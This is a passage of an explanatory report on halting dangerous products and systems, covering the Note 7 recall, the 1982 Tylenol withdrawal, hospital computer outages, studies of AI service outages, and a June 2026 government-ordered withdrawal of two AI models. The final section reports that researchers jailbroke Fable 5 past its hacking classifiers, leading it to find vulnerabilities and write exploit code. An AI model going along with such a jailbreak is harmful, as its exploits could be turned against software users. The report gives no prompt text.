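In the United States, updates to Android phones generally went through the carriers, so Samsung needed them to distribute its update. On the day Samsung announced the update, Verizon, the largest carrier, refused to distribute it. It said that some customers had no other phone and that disabling theirs during the holiday travel season could leave them unable to reach family or emergency services.

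A week later Verizon (2016) announced that it would send the update after all, but not until 5 January. T-Mobile had chosen 27 December, AT&T 5 January and Sprint 8 January, according to MacRumors (2016). Verizon's initial refusal therefore caused little delay compared with the other carriers, but it showed that a manufacturer might be unable to use a working remote shutdown without another company's agreement.

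Verizon had a reasonable argument for waiting. Americans had still not returned about 130,000 Note 7s by 9 December. At the overheating rate reported in the first month, these would have produced about seven incidents between 19 December and 5 January. The charging limit probably reduced that number, and only some of the phones were on Verizon's network. Verizon had to weigh this risk against the chance that somebody would need an ambulance and have no other phone. But owners had been able to get a refund or a different phone for two months, and a fire could also hurt people who had not chosen to keep a Note 7.

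In January, Verizon got around its own objection by routing all outgoing calls from the remaining Note 7s to customer service, except 911 calls. Pressman (2017), in *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won't Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones*, also reported that the company might bill these customers for the full price of the phone, since it had already refunded them. The call block preserved emergency calling, which Verizon had been most worried about losing, but did not by itself stop the battery from charging.

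### The last unreturned phones

| Date | Share returned in the US | Phones still out (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2016 | Nearly 85% | 285,000 |
| 9 December 2016 | More than 93% | 130,000 |
| Mid-January 2017 | 97% | 57,000 |

The percentages are Samsung's, and the numbers of phones follow from them if they refer to the 1.9 million in the second recall.

Recalls of consumer products rarely do so well. Pamela Gilbert, a former executive director of the CPSC, told Consumerist that the usual rate is often below 50%. Tim Baxter, Samsung America's president, thought the main reason for the success was that "the subject of the recall was actually the communication tool". Samsung and the carriers sent owners 23 million text messages, about a dozen for every phone in the American recall.

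It is less clear how much the disabling itself contributed to the returns. A little over half of the outstanding phones came back between early November and early December, when the only restriction on charging was the 60% limit. A similar share of the remainder came back over the next five or six weeks. By mid-January, three of the four big carriers had been sending the final update for less than two weeks, so the return rate may not yet have reflected the update's full effect. Owners also had financial reasons to return their phones, including a $100 credit towards another Samsung model.

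Some owners avoided the updates. Android Police (2017) reported that people on the forums Reddit and XDA were discussing how to block them. On 17 January Verizon said that "thousands" of its customers were still using the phone, despite the update that should have disabled it. Persuasion had already failed with these people, and at least some of them had the technical skill to resist a remote shutdown. But they still needed a carrier's network to make ordinary calls, so Verizon had another way to stop them. Nobody has similar control over people running downloaded copies of an open-weight AI model.

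Samsung's *Our safety promise* reports that owners worldwide had returned more than 96% of the three million phones by 23 January 2017, which leaves up to 120,000 unaccounted for. These were not necessarily still in use, because the update had disabled some and others had presumably been lost or left in drawers. Return rates also varied by country. When the worldwide rate was 90%, about 20% of South Korean buyers still had their phones, according to PhoneArena's *Galaxy Note 7 return rate hits 90%*.

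### The cost and the refurbished phone

The withdrawal reduced Samsung's operating profit by $5.3 billion, according to Fortune's *Samsung Explains Why Its Galaxy Note 7 Smartphones Kept Bursting Into Flames* (2017). That is about twice the US retail price of three million Note 7s, because Samsung also lost expected sales. Its mobile business's third-quarter earnings fell by 96% from a year earlier, and a South Korean finance ministry official estimated that the withdrawal cut the country's economic growth that quarter by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points (Fortune, 2016).

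Samsung could absorb the loss because it had other large businesses. Strong sales of computer chips helped push its share price to a record in January 2017. Customers could also switch easily to other phones, and most Americans in the exchange programme chose another Samsung phone. A company that sold only the Note 7 would have had much more reason to resist withdrawing it.

Samsung first said it would dispose of the returned phones, but environmental campaigners objected to the waste. In March 2017 the company said it would recover usable parts and sell refurbished phones in some markets. The refurbished model, the Galaxy Note Fan Edition, went on sale in South Korea on 7 July 2017, at a lower price and with about 9% less battery capacity. Investigators had found no fault in the phone apart from its batteries, so Samsung could sell much of the same hardware again nine months after withdrawing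 it.

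## The Tylenol withdrawal of 1982

Johnson & Johnson withdrew its Tylenol capsules from sale across the United States on 5 October 1982, after seven people in the Chicago area died from capsules containing cyanide. Its subsidiary McNeil made Tylenol, a brand of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol in Britain). Unlike the Note 7, which Samsung withdrew because of faulty batteries, Tylenol had nothing wrong with it when it left the factory. Somebody poisoned the capsules afterwards, and prosecutors have never charged anyone with the murders.

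Business schools teach the withdrawal as a model of good management. It is also probably the best-known example of a company withdrawing its own product without being ordered to. However, the records from 1982 support only part of the usual account.

### From the first deaths to the national withdrawal

Three of the victims belonged to one family and had taken capsules from the same bottle. Helen Jensen, a public health nurse, found the bottle at their house, saw that six capsules were missing and suspected a connection. An investigator noticed a smell of almonds, which can indicate cyanide. The county's toxicologist then found nearly three times a fatal dose in each of four remaining capsules. A 12-year-old victim's bottle came from the same manufacturing lot.

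According to *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982), Johnson & Johnson heard about the deaths from a newspaper reporter who called on the morning of 30 September. Arthur Hull Hayes, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described the following days to Congress two weeks later. His testimony survives in an Alaska legislative file with a letter from state senator Ziegler (1983).

| Date in 1982 | FDA advice to the public | National withdrawals by the company |
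|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Avoid Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules | One lot |
| 1 October | Same advice, with a press conference | A second lot |
| 4 October | Avoid non-prescription Tylenol capsules | No new withdrawal |
| 5 October | Avoid Extra-Strength and Regular Strength capsules | All Extra-Strength and Regular Strength capsules |

The company also removed all Extra-Strength capsules from greater Chicago before the national withdrawal. The city banned the sale and use of every Tylenol product. The Chicago History Museum credits Mayor Jane Byrne with acting within 48 hours. Time reported that on the first Thursday, police cars drove through the streets broadcasting warnings over loudspeakers.

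By early on 1 October, the company had good evidence that the poison had not come from its factories. The contaminated capsules came from two plants, in Pennsylvania and Texas, yet all the deaths were around Chicago. FDA chemists also found that a gelatin capsule starts to break down six or seven days after cyanide touches it, and the capsules from victims' bottles were only beginning to do so. The poisoner had most likely taken bottles from shops, put cyanide in some of the capsules and returned the bottles to the shelves. Neither the snap-top bottles nor their cartons had a seal, so customers could not easily tell that a bottle had been opened.

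Late on Monday 4 October, the FDA received a report that a man in Oroville, California, had fallen ill after taking Tylenol. He recovered, but his capsules contained strychnine, another poison. The next day the company told shops nationwide to remove all Tylenol capsules. Tablets stayed on sale in most of the country.

Moore puts the withdrawal at 31 million bottles, with a retail value of more than $100 million. This is the number the company asked people to return, and fewer came back. In 1986 the company's chief executive, James Burke, recalled that many customers and shops had not wanted to return their capsules, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet.

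The FDA and other agencies tested 1.7 million capsules and found no cyanide outside the Chicago area, so the national withdrawal probably removed very little poison, although it deprived imitators of an easy target. The earlier withdrawal around Chicago was more important for finding the original poisoner's remaining capsules. An eighth contaminated bottle, bought in the suburb of Wheaton, was found in late October, according to the University Daily Kansan's *Poison-tainted Tylenol bottle purchased in Chicago suburb* (1982).

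### Who wanted a national recall

Johnson & Johnson at first reacted only to the regional problem. It recalled two lots and cleared the shelves around Chicago, and it did not withdraw the capsules nationally until the sixth day. The usual account gives James Burke the credit for the national recall. Yang (2007) writes in *Getting a handle on a scandal* that Burke could have "simply reacted to the regional problem" but recalled the capsules everywhere. Knowledge at Wharton's *Tylenol and the Legacy of J&J's James Burke* calls his actions a legendary example of crisis management.

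In Moore's article, Burke says he was already arguing for a recall of all Extra-Strength capsules when he met the FBI and the FDA in Washington on 4 October. Both agencies advised him not to rush. The FBI thought a recall would show the poisoner that he could bring a large company "to its knees", and the FDA thought it might cause more anxiety than it relieved. The FDA agreed to a recall only after the strychnine case.

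This story may well be true, but it comes from Burke, who was trying to rebuild the brand at the time. Hayes did not mention this advice in his prepared testimony. If Burke was right, the FDA was telling Americans not to swallow the capsules while advising the company to leave them in the shops. There was some sense in this, because officials can retract a warning more easily than a company can restock shops nationwide. But a warning protects only people who have heard it. In the company's first surveys, 94% of consumers knew that the poisonings involved Tylenol, which still left roughly ten million adults who might not have known.

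The FDA had no general power to order a drug recall in 1982. It could request one, warn the public, or ask a court to let it seize adulterated drugs. Seizing the whole national stock would have been difficult to justify when almost every bottle was safe. Cities and states could ban sales, but only within their own borders. A quick national withdrawal of Tylenol therefore depended on the manufacturer, whereas the FAA could ground the American 737 MAX fleet with a single order.

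Nobody forced Johnson & Johnson to withdraw the capsules nationally, but by then the FDA had been warning the whole country against them for five days, and selling them in Chicago was illegal. Many of the bottles would have sat unsold anyway, so the company gave up much less revenue than it would have in a normal week.

### Why the withdrawal suited the company

Tylenol had about 35% of the American painkiller market and earned 15% to 20% of Johnson & Johnson's profits. A few more poisonings might have been enough to make people associate the name with death, and the company could then have lost most of that business. It also had other products to protect. Its surveys found that fewer than 1% of consumers knew before the poisonings that Johnson & Johnson owned Tylenol. Within weeks more than 47% knew, and Burke worried about the effect on the company's own name.

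The decision was easier because the poisoner came from outside the company. In the surveys, 87% of Tylenol users said the manufacturer was not responsible for the deaths, so a recall did not look like a confession. It was also easier for the company to be open with reporters. It first told them it kept no cyanide at its Pennsylvania site, then discovered that a testing laboratory there used some, and corrected itself the next morning. That correction would have been much harder for a company that suspected its own factory.

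The withdrawal did little harm to patients because they could take other painkillers, including other companies' acetaminophen. These alternatives also made delay dangerous for Johnson & Johnson, because customers who distrusted Tylenol could switch brands. But the company had its own substitute, Tylenol tablets, which it offered in exchange for customers' capsules.

The company also had a legal reason to act. After the recall, McNeil sued its insurers to recover the cost, and a federal judge ruled against it. The opinion, *McNeilab, Inc. v. North River Ins. Co.* (Barry, 1986), records McNeil's admission that it would have been negligent, or grossly negligent, if its capsules had stayed on sale and killed more people. Barry thought criminal charges might also have followed. McNeil had an incentive to stress this danger because it was arguing that the recall had saved the insurers from larger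 claims. Even so, any company that knew about seven deaths and kept selling would have been in serious legal trouble.

Burke testified that the recall had both moral and business motives. There is no reason to doubt that he wanted to prevent deaths, but the recall also served his company's interests, so the case is weak evidence of what executives do when saving lives conflicts with business interests.

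The recall cost about $100 million before tax, mostly for buying back bottles and shipping them to disposal sites. That was about a fifth of Tylenol's expected 1983 sales. Johnson & Johnson had no recall insurance because it had judged the premiums too expensive. Burke said the decisions would have been much tougher if Tylenol had been a separate company, and that he had trouble convincing McNeil's staff that the cost didn't matter. Like Samsung with the Note 7, Johnson & Johnson had other businesses to absorb the loss.

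### Sealed bottles and the return to the shops

Sales of Tylenol products initially fell by 80%, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that the brand's market share dropped from 35% to 7%. Half of the people surveyed said they were unlikely to buy even the tablets, which had not been poisoned. Industry experts thought the brand was finished, according to Yang.

Burke refused to rename Tylenol. On 11 November, less than six weeks after the national withdrawal, the company presented a new capsule package with three seals, as Behof (1982) reported. It also promised to replace capsules that customers had thrown away, and sent more than 2,000 salespeople to persuade doctors and pharmacists to recommend Tylenol tablets. Tylenol eventually regained and then exceeded its old market share, according to Barry.

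Meanwhile, the FDA had published a rule on 5 November that extended the company's remedy to most non-prescription medicines. Their packaging now had to show visible signs if somebody had opened it. The FDA listed eleven suitable designs, including shrink-wrapped bottles and foil seals under the cap, and let manufacturers choose. Capsules packaged from 7 February 1983 had to comply, and tablets followed in May. Shops had until February 1984 to clear most of their old stock.

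Johnson & Johnson had asked for such a rule. In its *Letter to the Honorable Richard S. Schweiker* (1982), addressed to the health secretary, the company said regulation was necessary to restore consumers' confidence. It also had a commercial reason to want a rule, because if it covered every brand, Tylenol's competitors would have to pay for seals too.

Nobody had caught the poisoner when the capsules returned, and the new seals could not stop another attack. The FDA acknowledged that no package could be tamper-proof and said it would treat any label suggesting otherwise as false. To resume sales, a manufacturer had to make it possible for customers to see whether somebody had opened the bottle. A manufacturer could do this in weeks, but the protection relied on customers to check the packaging.

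### The death that ended the capsules

On 8 February 1986, Diane Elsroth died in Yonkers, New York, after taking cyanide-filled Tylenol capsules from one of the new packages. Five days later, the FDA found a second contaminated bottle from a nearby shop and told consumers nationwide to avoid the capsules.

Johnson & Johnson asked shops to stop selling the capsules, but this time Burke did not order a national recall. At a press conference on 14 February, he said he did not think a recall would accomplish anything at that point. He hoped that an explanation would emerge and that customers would want the company to keep selling the capsules. He also admitted the company did not know how to improve its packaging. Several large pharmacy chains had cleared their shelves before the company's request, and by that day at least seven states, including New York and California, had banned sales.

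On 17 February the company stopped selling all its non-prescription capsules, both in the United States and in 14 other countries where it sold Tylenol capsules, according to NZPA-AP's *Pain-killer sales stopped*. Capsules brought in about a third of the $525 million that Tylenol products earned each year, the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product* reported. But the company already made caplets, capsule-shaped solid pills that are much harder to poison without leaving a trace. Two of its plants went from two shifts a day to three to make enough replacements, according to Pink Sheet's *McNeil Tylenol Caplet and Tablet Production Is Running Triple Time*.

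Competing brands stayed on sale after Johnson & Johnson withdrew Tylenol in 1982, although the danger applied to any capsule in an unsealed bottle. American Home Products began making its acetaminophen pills around the clock to meet the extra demand. Bristol-Myers gave up non-prescription capsules in 1986, but only after somebody put cyanide in its Excedrin and killed two people in Washington State (Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers Discontinuing OTC Capsule Business* reported the decision). The FDA was still inclined to let each manufacturer decide whether to stop selling capsules. Each company halted its product when the deaths involved its own brand, and no voluntary decision removed all the vulnerable capsules at once.

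### When a company might not stop

Johnson & Johnson knew within a day that its capsules had killed people, because a laboratory could detect the cyanide. A company with only a suspicion has a harder choice, since it may destroy a good product over a false alarm. Procter & Gamble recalled its Encaprin aspirin capsules in 1986 after a poisoning threat that proved to be a hoax, and the brand never recovered. Boeing had no proof that the two MAX crashes shared a cause, and it defended the aircraft until regulators in most of the world had grounded it.

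If the cyanide had come from McNeil's factory, the company would have had a stronger legal duty to warn customers, but its managers would also have had more to hide and more reason to hope that no one else would die. McNeil's later record is not encouraging. Pink Sheet's *McNeil Expands Tylenol Recall As FDA Criticizes Firm's Response To AERs* reports that the FDA objected to how the company reacted to signs of contaminated packaging. According to Courthouse News Service, McNeil recalled 126 million bottles of medicine for infants and children in April 2010, the same month FDA inspectors reported problems with its testing and record keeping. Different managers ran the company by then and the danger was much less obvious, so this is only weak evidence about what Burke would have done.

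The company might also have acted differently if it had expected to lose its customers permanently. Its surveys suggested that frequent users were the most willing to return, and one executive thought Tylenol would still lead the market with half its previous sales. It also kept selling tablets throughout. Moore warned that waiting too long could give competitors an enormous lead, but the company needed only a few weeks to design a new package. It would have been far harder to choose a halt of a year or more, with no substitute to sell and competitors free to carry on. Voluntary pauses by AI companies can carry a similar risk.

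## Computer outages that nobody planned

Johnson & Johnson, Samsung and the FAA all stopped something because it was dangerous, so it is hard to separate the effects of the halt from the effects of the danger. Air travel fell in late 2001 partly because people were afraid to fly, not just because the airspace had closed. A computer outage usually has a cause unrelated to how people were using the computers, which makes it easier to measure what they lost during the outage.

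Economists call this kind of event a natural experiment. An accident takes a technology away from some people while similar people keep it, and researchers compare how the two groups fare. The comparison is fair if the timing of the accident was unrelated to the outcome and the second group kept the technology throughout. For example, researchers studying a hospital whose computers failed on a Saturday need to compare it with other hospitals, because hospitals admit different patients at weekends even without an outage.

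An outage can do more damage than a deliberate halt of the same length. Staff get no warning, so they cannot finish what they are doing or print the records they will need. Nobody chooses the order in which systems stop either, whereas air traffic controllers in 2001 could direct aircraft to land one at a time. But people expect the system back soon, so they can put work off, and because everybody wants it back, nobody has to defend keeping it off.

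### The CrowdStrike failure

Many large organisations use Falcon, a program from the security company CrowdStrike, to watch for attacks on their computers. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers at the same time. A programming error made the computers that installed the update crash and restart.

Withdrawing the update could protect only the computers that had not yet received it. The others crashed before they could download a correction, so somebody had to repair each one in person. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took some organisations days. CrowdStrike had stopped millions of machines from one place but could not restart them remotely. Airbus's A320 correction also needed a technician at each aircraft, but there were far fewer aircraft and airlines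 already had technicians to service them.

Airlines cancelled thousands of flights worldwide. The failure also affected large banks and US government systems, and some factories and ports briefly shut down. Hospitals cancelled non-urgent operations because staff could not open patients' records, and several of the largest American medical laboratories had delays or could not process results. Digital Health Insights gives estimated losses of $5 billion to $10 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and close to $2 billion for health care. The wide first range suggests that these estimates are rough.

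### Measuring the outage from outside

Tully and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, San Diego, were already scanning hospital networks over the internet to detect ransomware attacks when the CrowdStrike update went out. They studied American hospitals that keep their records in Epic's software, from two weeks before the outage to two weeks after.

Every three hours, they tried each hospital's internet addresses and counted how many answered. They recorded a disruption when the count differed from the hospital's average over the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations, a measure of how much the count normally varied. Every two and a half hours, they also sent requests to the interfaces through which outside software reads patient records, and noted which failed to reply.

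Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had a disruption immediately after the update. The address scans identified 553 of them and the records interfaces 299, with 93 hospitals in both groups. About 58% of the disruptions found by the address scans ended within six hours, but 8% lasted more than two days. The paper describes these as percentages of services, but they only fit as percentages of the 553 hospitals. Failures of the records interfaces rose from about six a day before the outage to 128 on 19 July.

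Four of the researchers then tried to work out what each of 1,098 failed services was for, partly by visiting its web address. They classed 239 (22%) as directly relevant to patients, including fetal monitoring systems, programs for viewing scans, and records from ambulance crews. More than half either had no relevance to patients or were services the researchers could not identify. This group included donation pages and software that hospitals were still testing.

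The 34% figure therefore covers any disruption visible from outside, including some that no patient would have noticed. The two-standard-deviation rule would probably also flag a few hospitals on an ordinary day. But scans of public addresses miss computers that only staff inside the hospital can reach, so the researchers may have overlooked some serious failures. They did not measure whether patients came to harm.

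They also know of no government body, company or trade association that can monitor the country's hospital computer systems in near real time. An official who wanted to halt a widely used program would have the same problem, because nobody has a full list of the hospital equipment that would stop with it.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files or systems so that criminals can demand payment to restore them. Ransomware attacks on hospitals are more useful than the CrowdStrike failure for measuring deaths, because they hit different hospitals at different times and often last much longer.

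The main study of these attacks is *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026). An earlier manuscript by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay describes the method in detail. The researchers identified 74 attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They linked the attacks to claims under Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, and followed each hospital for about five weeks before and after the attack.

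Hospitals treated 17 to 24% fewer patients in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract, reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Deaths are harder to compare, because a hospital under attack sends some ambulances elsewhere and so treats a different mix of patients. The researchers therefore concentrated on people who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack. In simplified form, they estimated:

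effect on the death rate = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Here A₁ is the in-hospital death rate among patients who were already in an attacked hospital on the day the attack was discovered. A₀ is the rate among patients whose stay at the same hospital ended in the previous five weeks. C₁ and C₀ are the same rates at comparison hospitals. The second bracket is necessary because long stays are more likely than short ones to include any particular day, so the patients in a hospital on that day are sicker than its average patient.

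The manuscript's first main estimate is that an attack raised the in-hospital death rate by 0.77 percentage points, or 21%, compared with hospitals in the same state but outside the attacked hospital's local market. This result was only marginally significant (P = 0.07), meaning that chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7% of the time if attacks had no effect. The second is an increase of 1.2 points, or 36%, compared with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. The published abstract puts the increase at 34 to 38%, close to the higher estimate. Three or four in every 100 of these patients would normally die in hospital, so these estimates amount to roughly one more death per 100.

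The effect was larger, at 1.3 to 1.9 points, in the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, which supports the idea that losing the computers caused the deaths. But the manuscript found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients who died in hospital may have been so ill that they would have died soon anyway. Attacks probably kill patients, but the number is uncertain, and the study covers only one group of mostly older people.

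The total also depends on whether neighbouring hospitals can take displaced patients. In the manuscript, emergency visits fell at attacked hospitals but not across the local market, because other hospitals took nearly all the displaced patients. Death rates at those other hospitals did not rise, but neighbouring hospitals have sometimes come under strain. The American Hospital Association (2023) reported that during a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases.

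Neighbouring hospitals cannot help as much when they lose their computers too. In 2017 the WannaCry virus infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, which diverted ambulances, cancelled operations and delayed cancer treatment, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. The CrowdStrike failure simultaneously disrupted a third of the hospitals that Tully and colleagues scanned. A death rate measured while neighbouring hospitals are working normally may therefore underestimate the rate in a halt that affects every hospital at once. It could also overestimate the rate in a planned halt, which would give hospitals time to prepare.

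### Falling back on paper

Hospitals that lose their computers fall back on "downtime procedures", which mostly means paper. During the CrowdStrike outage, clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, had to write patient information by hand. Two years later, its executives told Healthcare Brew that they had learned lessons about preparing for another outage. Hospitals can practise by treating planned downtime as a drill. But Tully and colleagues note that staff are often underprepared for these procedures and that medical errors become more likely during their use.

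When a hospital's computers fail, staff can keep records on paper, but paper cannot replace a scanner. During a 2020 ransomware attack on Universal Health Services, an American hospital chain, an employee said that doctors could not see any X-rays or CT scans. McGlave and colleagues found that attacked hospitals' outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44% in the first week, a much larger drop than in patient numbers. In 2022, emergency nurses at a hospital in Washington State reportedly called 911 during an attack, saying they were "drowning" in patients.

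A fallback also gets worse if nobody uses it. Japan could burn more gas and oil after 2011 because its power companies still had old plants they could run. A hospital's paper system needs forms, which are easy to store, and staff who know how to use them, a skill that is harder to maintain. Nurses who trained with electronic records may never have run a ward on paper, and they have less reason to learn the longer the computers work well.

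### How often AI services fail

AI services break down far more often than hospital networks do. The network-testing company Ookla counted the days on which users of four major AI apps reported problems at more than ten times an app's usual rate. It found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The counts are based on user complaints, so the increase may partly reflect people relying on the apps more and noticing failures sooner.

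Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a registry of outages at companies that develop large AI models, mainly from their status pages and other incident reports. It includes 709 disruptions at 17 companies to the services software developers use, each lasting 1 to 24 hours. The average was just under four hours. At least one of the 17 companies was having such a disruption during about 14% of the hours between January 2025 and mid-October 2026.

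About 95% of the companies' status reports gave no cause. Among those that did, the most common cause was a failure at a cloud provider the company depended on (27%), followed by faulty changes to software or settings (20%) and too much demand (19%). Researchers have to be careful with outages caused by heavy demand, because whatever made people use the AI more that day could also have affected their work.

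### Customer support and everyday office work

One of the earliest studies of AI outages looked at customer-support workers whose software suggested replies to customers. When the system failed, workers who had been using it still did better than those who never had, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. They had apparently learned good answers from the suggestions.

This result is encouraging, but it may not apply to newer ways of using AI. The support workers kept practising their job because they read each suggestion and decided whether to send it, and they ignored most suggestions. Someone who asks an AI agent to write a whole program and then accepts what it produces gets much less practice. The outages were also rare and lasted a few hours at most, so the estimates are imprecise.

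In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without AI language models for four working days. The participants, mostly students, wrote at least five diary entries a day and gave interviews afterwards. Some put tasks off until the study ended, and one stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Others worked overtime because they had underestimated how long tasks would take. A junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". But participants also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

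The diary study examined voluntary withdrawal rather than an outage, and it had no comparison group or measure of how much work people completed. It probably missed some of the most dependent users because they could decline to take part. One student said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not think she could.

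### Trading on the stock market

Stock markets record every trade, so researchers can look for changes during outages of only a few hours. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume on American stock exchanges fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. It fell more for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). This is consistent with investors using ChatGPT to interpret the news. A general drop in internet traffic would be less likely to affect those companies more than others.

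Prices also seem to reflect new information more slowly during outages, according to *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*. But AI may lead investors to make the same mistakes. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* used 21 full ChatGPT outages during trading hours in 2023 and 2024 to study whether the tool makes small investors trade alike, and concluded that this effect adds a new risk to the whole market. A short ChatGPT outage may therefore leave the market less well informed while slightly reducing that risk.

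Studies like these can't show who was using ChatGPT. If trading had not changed, it might have been because investors did not need the tool or because few of them used it.

### New trading programs and old ones

Wu partly solves this problem by studying the same traders at two stages, when they write automated trading programs and when they run them. The programs run on Ethereum, a public network for digital currency and other financial transactions. They make money by, for example, buying a currency on one exchange and selling it at a higher price on another. Ethereum records both the release of a new program and its later trades, so Wu could check separately whether AI outages affected each stage.

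Wu counted how many of 8,997 network addresses released a new trading program each day, and related this to the number of hours that Anthropic's or OpenAI's services for developers were down:

expected releases on day t = exp(α + β₀Hₜ + β₁Hₜ₋₁ + β₂Hₜ₋₂ + β₃Hₜ₋₃ + other terms)

Here Hₜ is the number of outage hours on day t, Hₜ₋₁ the number on the day before, and so on. The other terms adjust for the day of the week and the month. An eight-hour outage multiplies expected releases k days later by exp(8βₖ), and a factor of 1 would mean no effect.

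| Days after an eight-hour outage | Releases relative to normal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Releases fell by a third on the day of the outage and again two days later. Wu suggests that the first fall came from programs in final testing and the second from programs that developers were still writing. Wu also describes a rebound on the third day, when the delayed programs came out, but the interval for that day includes zero. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, with an interval from almost zero to 31%.

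The same traders released other kinds of programs at close to their normal rate, so a general slowdown on outage days is a less likely explanation. The result also held when Wu adjusted for failures at cloud providers. The effect was smaller on Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, where the number of traders releasing a new trading program was 12% below normal two days after an outage.

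Meanwhile, programs already running mostly carried on. Trades that exploited price differences stayed at 99% of their normal rate during outages. These programs have to act within milliseconds, and an online language model takes several seconds to answer, so traders can't use one to decide on each trade. But programs that sell off the collateral of borrowers in trouble made only a quarter to a half as many sales as usual. Such sales depend on sudden price movements, and Wu could not establish why there were fewer of them.

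If Wu is right, shutting down AI services would stop people from making new software with AI, but most of what they had already made would keep running. An ordinary program that a model wrote last year would still work, but an AI agent that calls a model at every step would stop immediately.

### Short outages and long ones

An outage of a few hours mainly affects work that cannot wait. The diarists who put tasks off for four days lost little, and Wu's developers may have released some of their delayed programs by the end of the week. A month without AI would also affect work that people can postpone for a day but not longer.

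Most AI outages leave other AI services running. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* describes employees looking for replacements on their own during a 34-hour ChatGPT outage, even though many companies forbid public AI tools. Wu could not see whether traders switched to another company's model. If many did, losing every model at once would have a larger effect than any of these studies found. Substitutes may also explain why longer withdrawals have not always had clear effects. Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on programmers' output in a study summarised in *Beyond Code* (2025), and neither did the Fable 5 suspension in Hua (2026), *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*.

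The effect of an outage may also grow as people rely on AI for longer. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) sets out an economic model in which each person has a "debt" b, the gap between what their work demands and what they could do unaided. When AI fails or becomes unreliable, their output falls by an amount

κ × z × b

where z is the severity of the disruption and κ is a constant that determines how costly the gap is. People who rely heavily on AI learn less, so b grows while everything is working and nobody notices. An outage of the same severity would then do more damage in 2030 than in 2026. This is an assumption built into the model, not something that researchers have measured, and the customer-support workers are a counterexample because using AI made them better at working without it. Which of these happens probably depends on whether people use AI to learn a task or to avoid doing it.

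People would also adapt to a long halt in ways they would not bother with during a short one. They could relearn old methods, hire staff or drop work that was not worth doing by hand. Hospitals seem to adapt in a similar way. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, hospitals that have to use downtime procedures after a cyberattack do so for more than 24 days on average, yet Neprash and colleagues found that patient numbers recovered within three weeks. These figures come from different sets of attacks, but they suggest that many hospitals return to their usual number of patients before all their systems are working again. They can do this because they still employ doctors and nurses. A company that had replaced its staff with AI agents would first have to find people who knew how to do the work.

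## AI systems that have already been halted

People seldom stop an AI system after it causes harm. Perez used two language models to classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Where somebody could have stopped the system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly legal authority for informational and economic harms, and mostly technical ability for physical harms and AI agents. The most prominent halt is the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026, on the orders of the US government.

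### Three days from release to withdrawal

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which came with smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

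Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

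Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m. they called and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not comply. It received a written directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive took effect immediately, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

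Anthropic withdrew a hosted model worldwide less than five hours after receiving the order. Other companies that offered Fable 5 in their own products had to withdraw it too. GitHub (2026) suspended it in Copilot, a programming assistant, the same day. This is good evidence that a single firm can stop its own hosted model within hours. However, the telephone request had failed, and Anthropic acted only when the government threatened penalties. Chubu Electric, by contrast, closed its Hamaoka reactors after a request that had no legal force.

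### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

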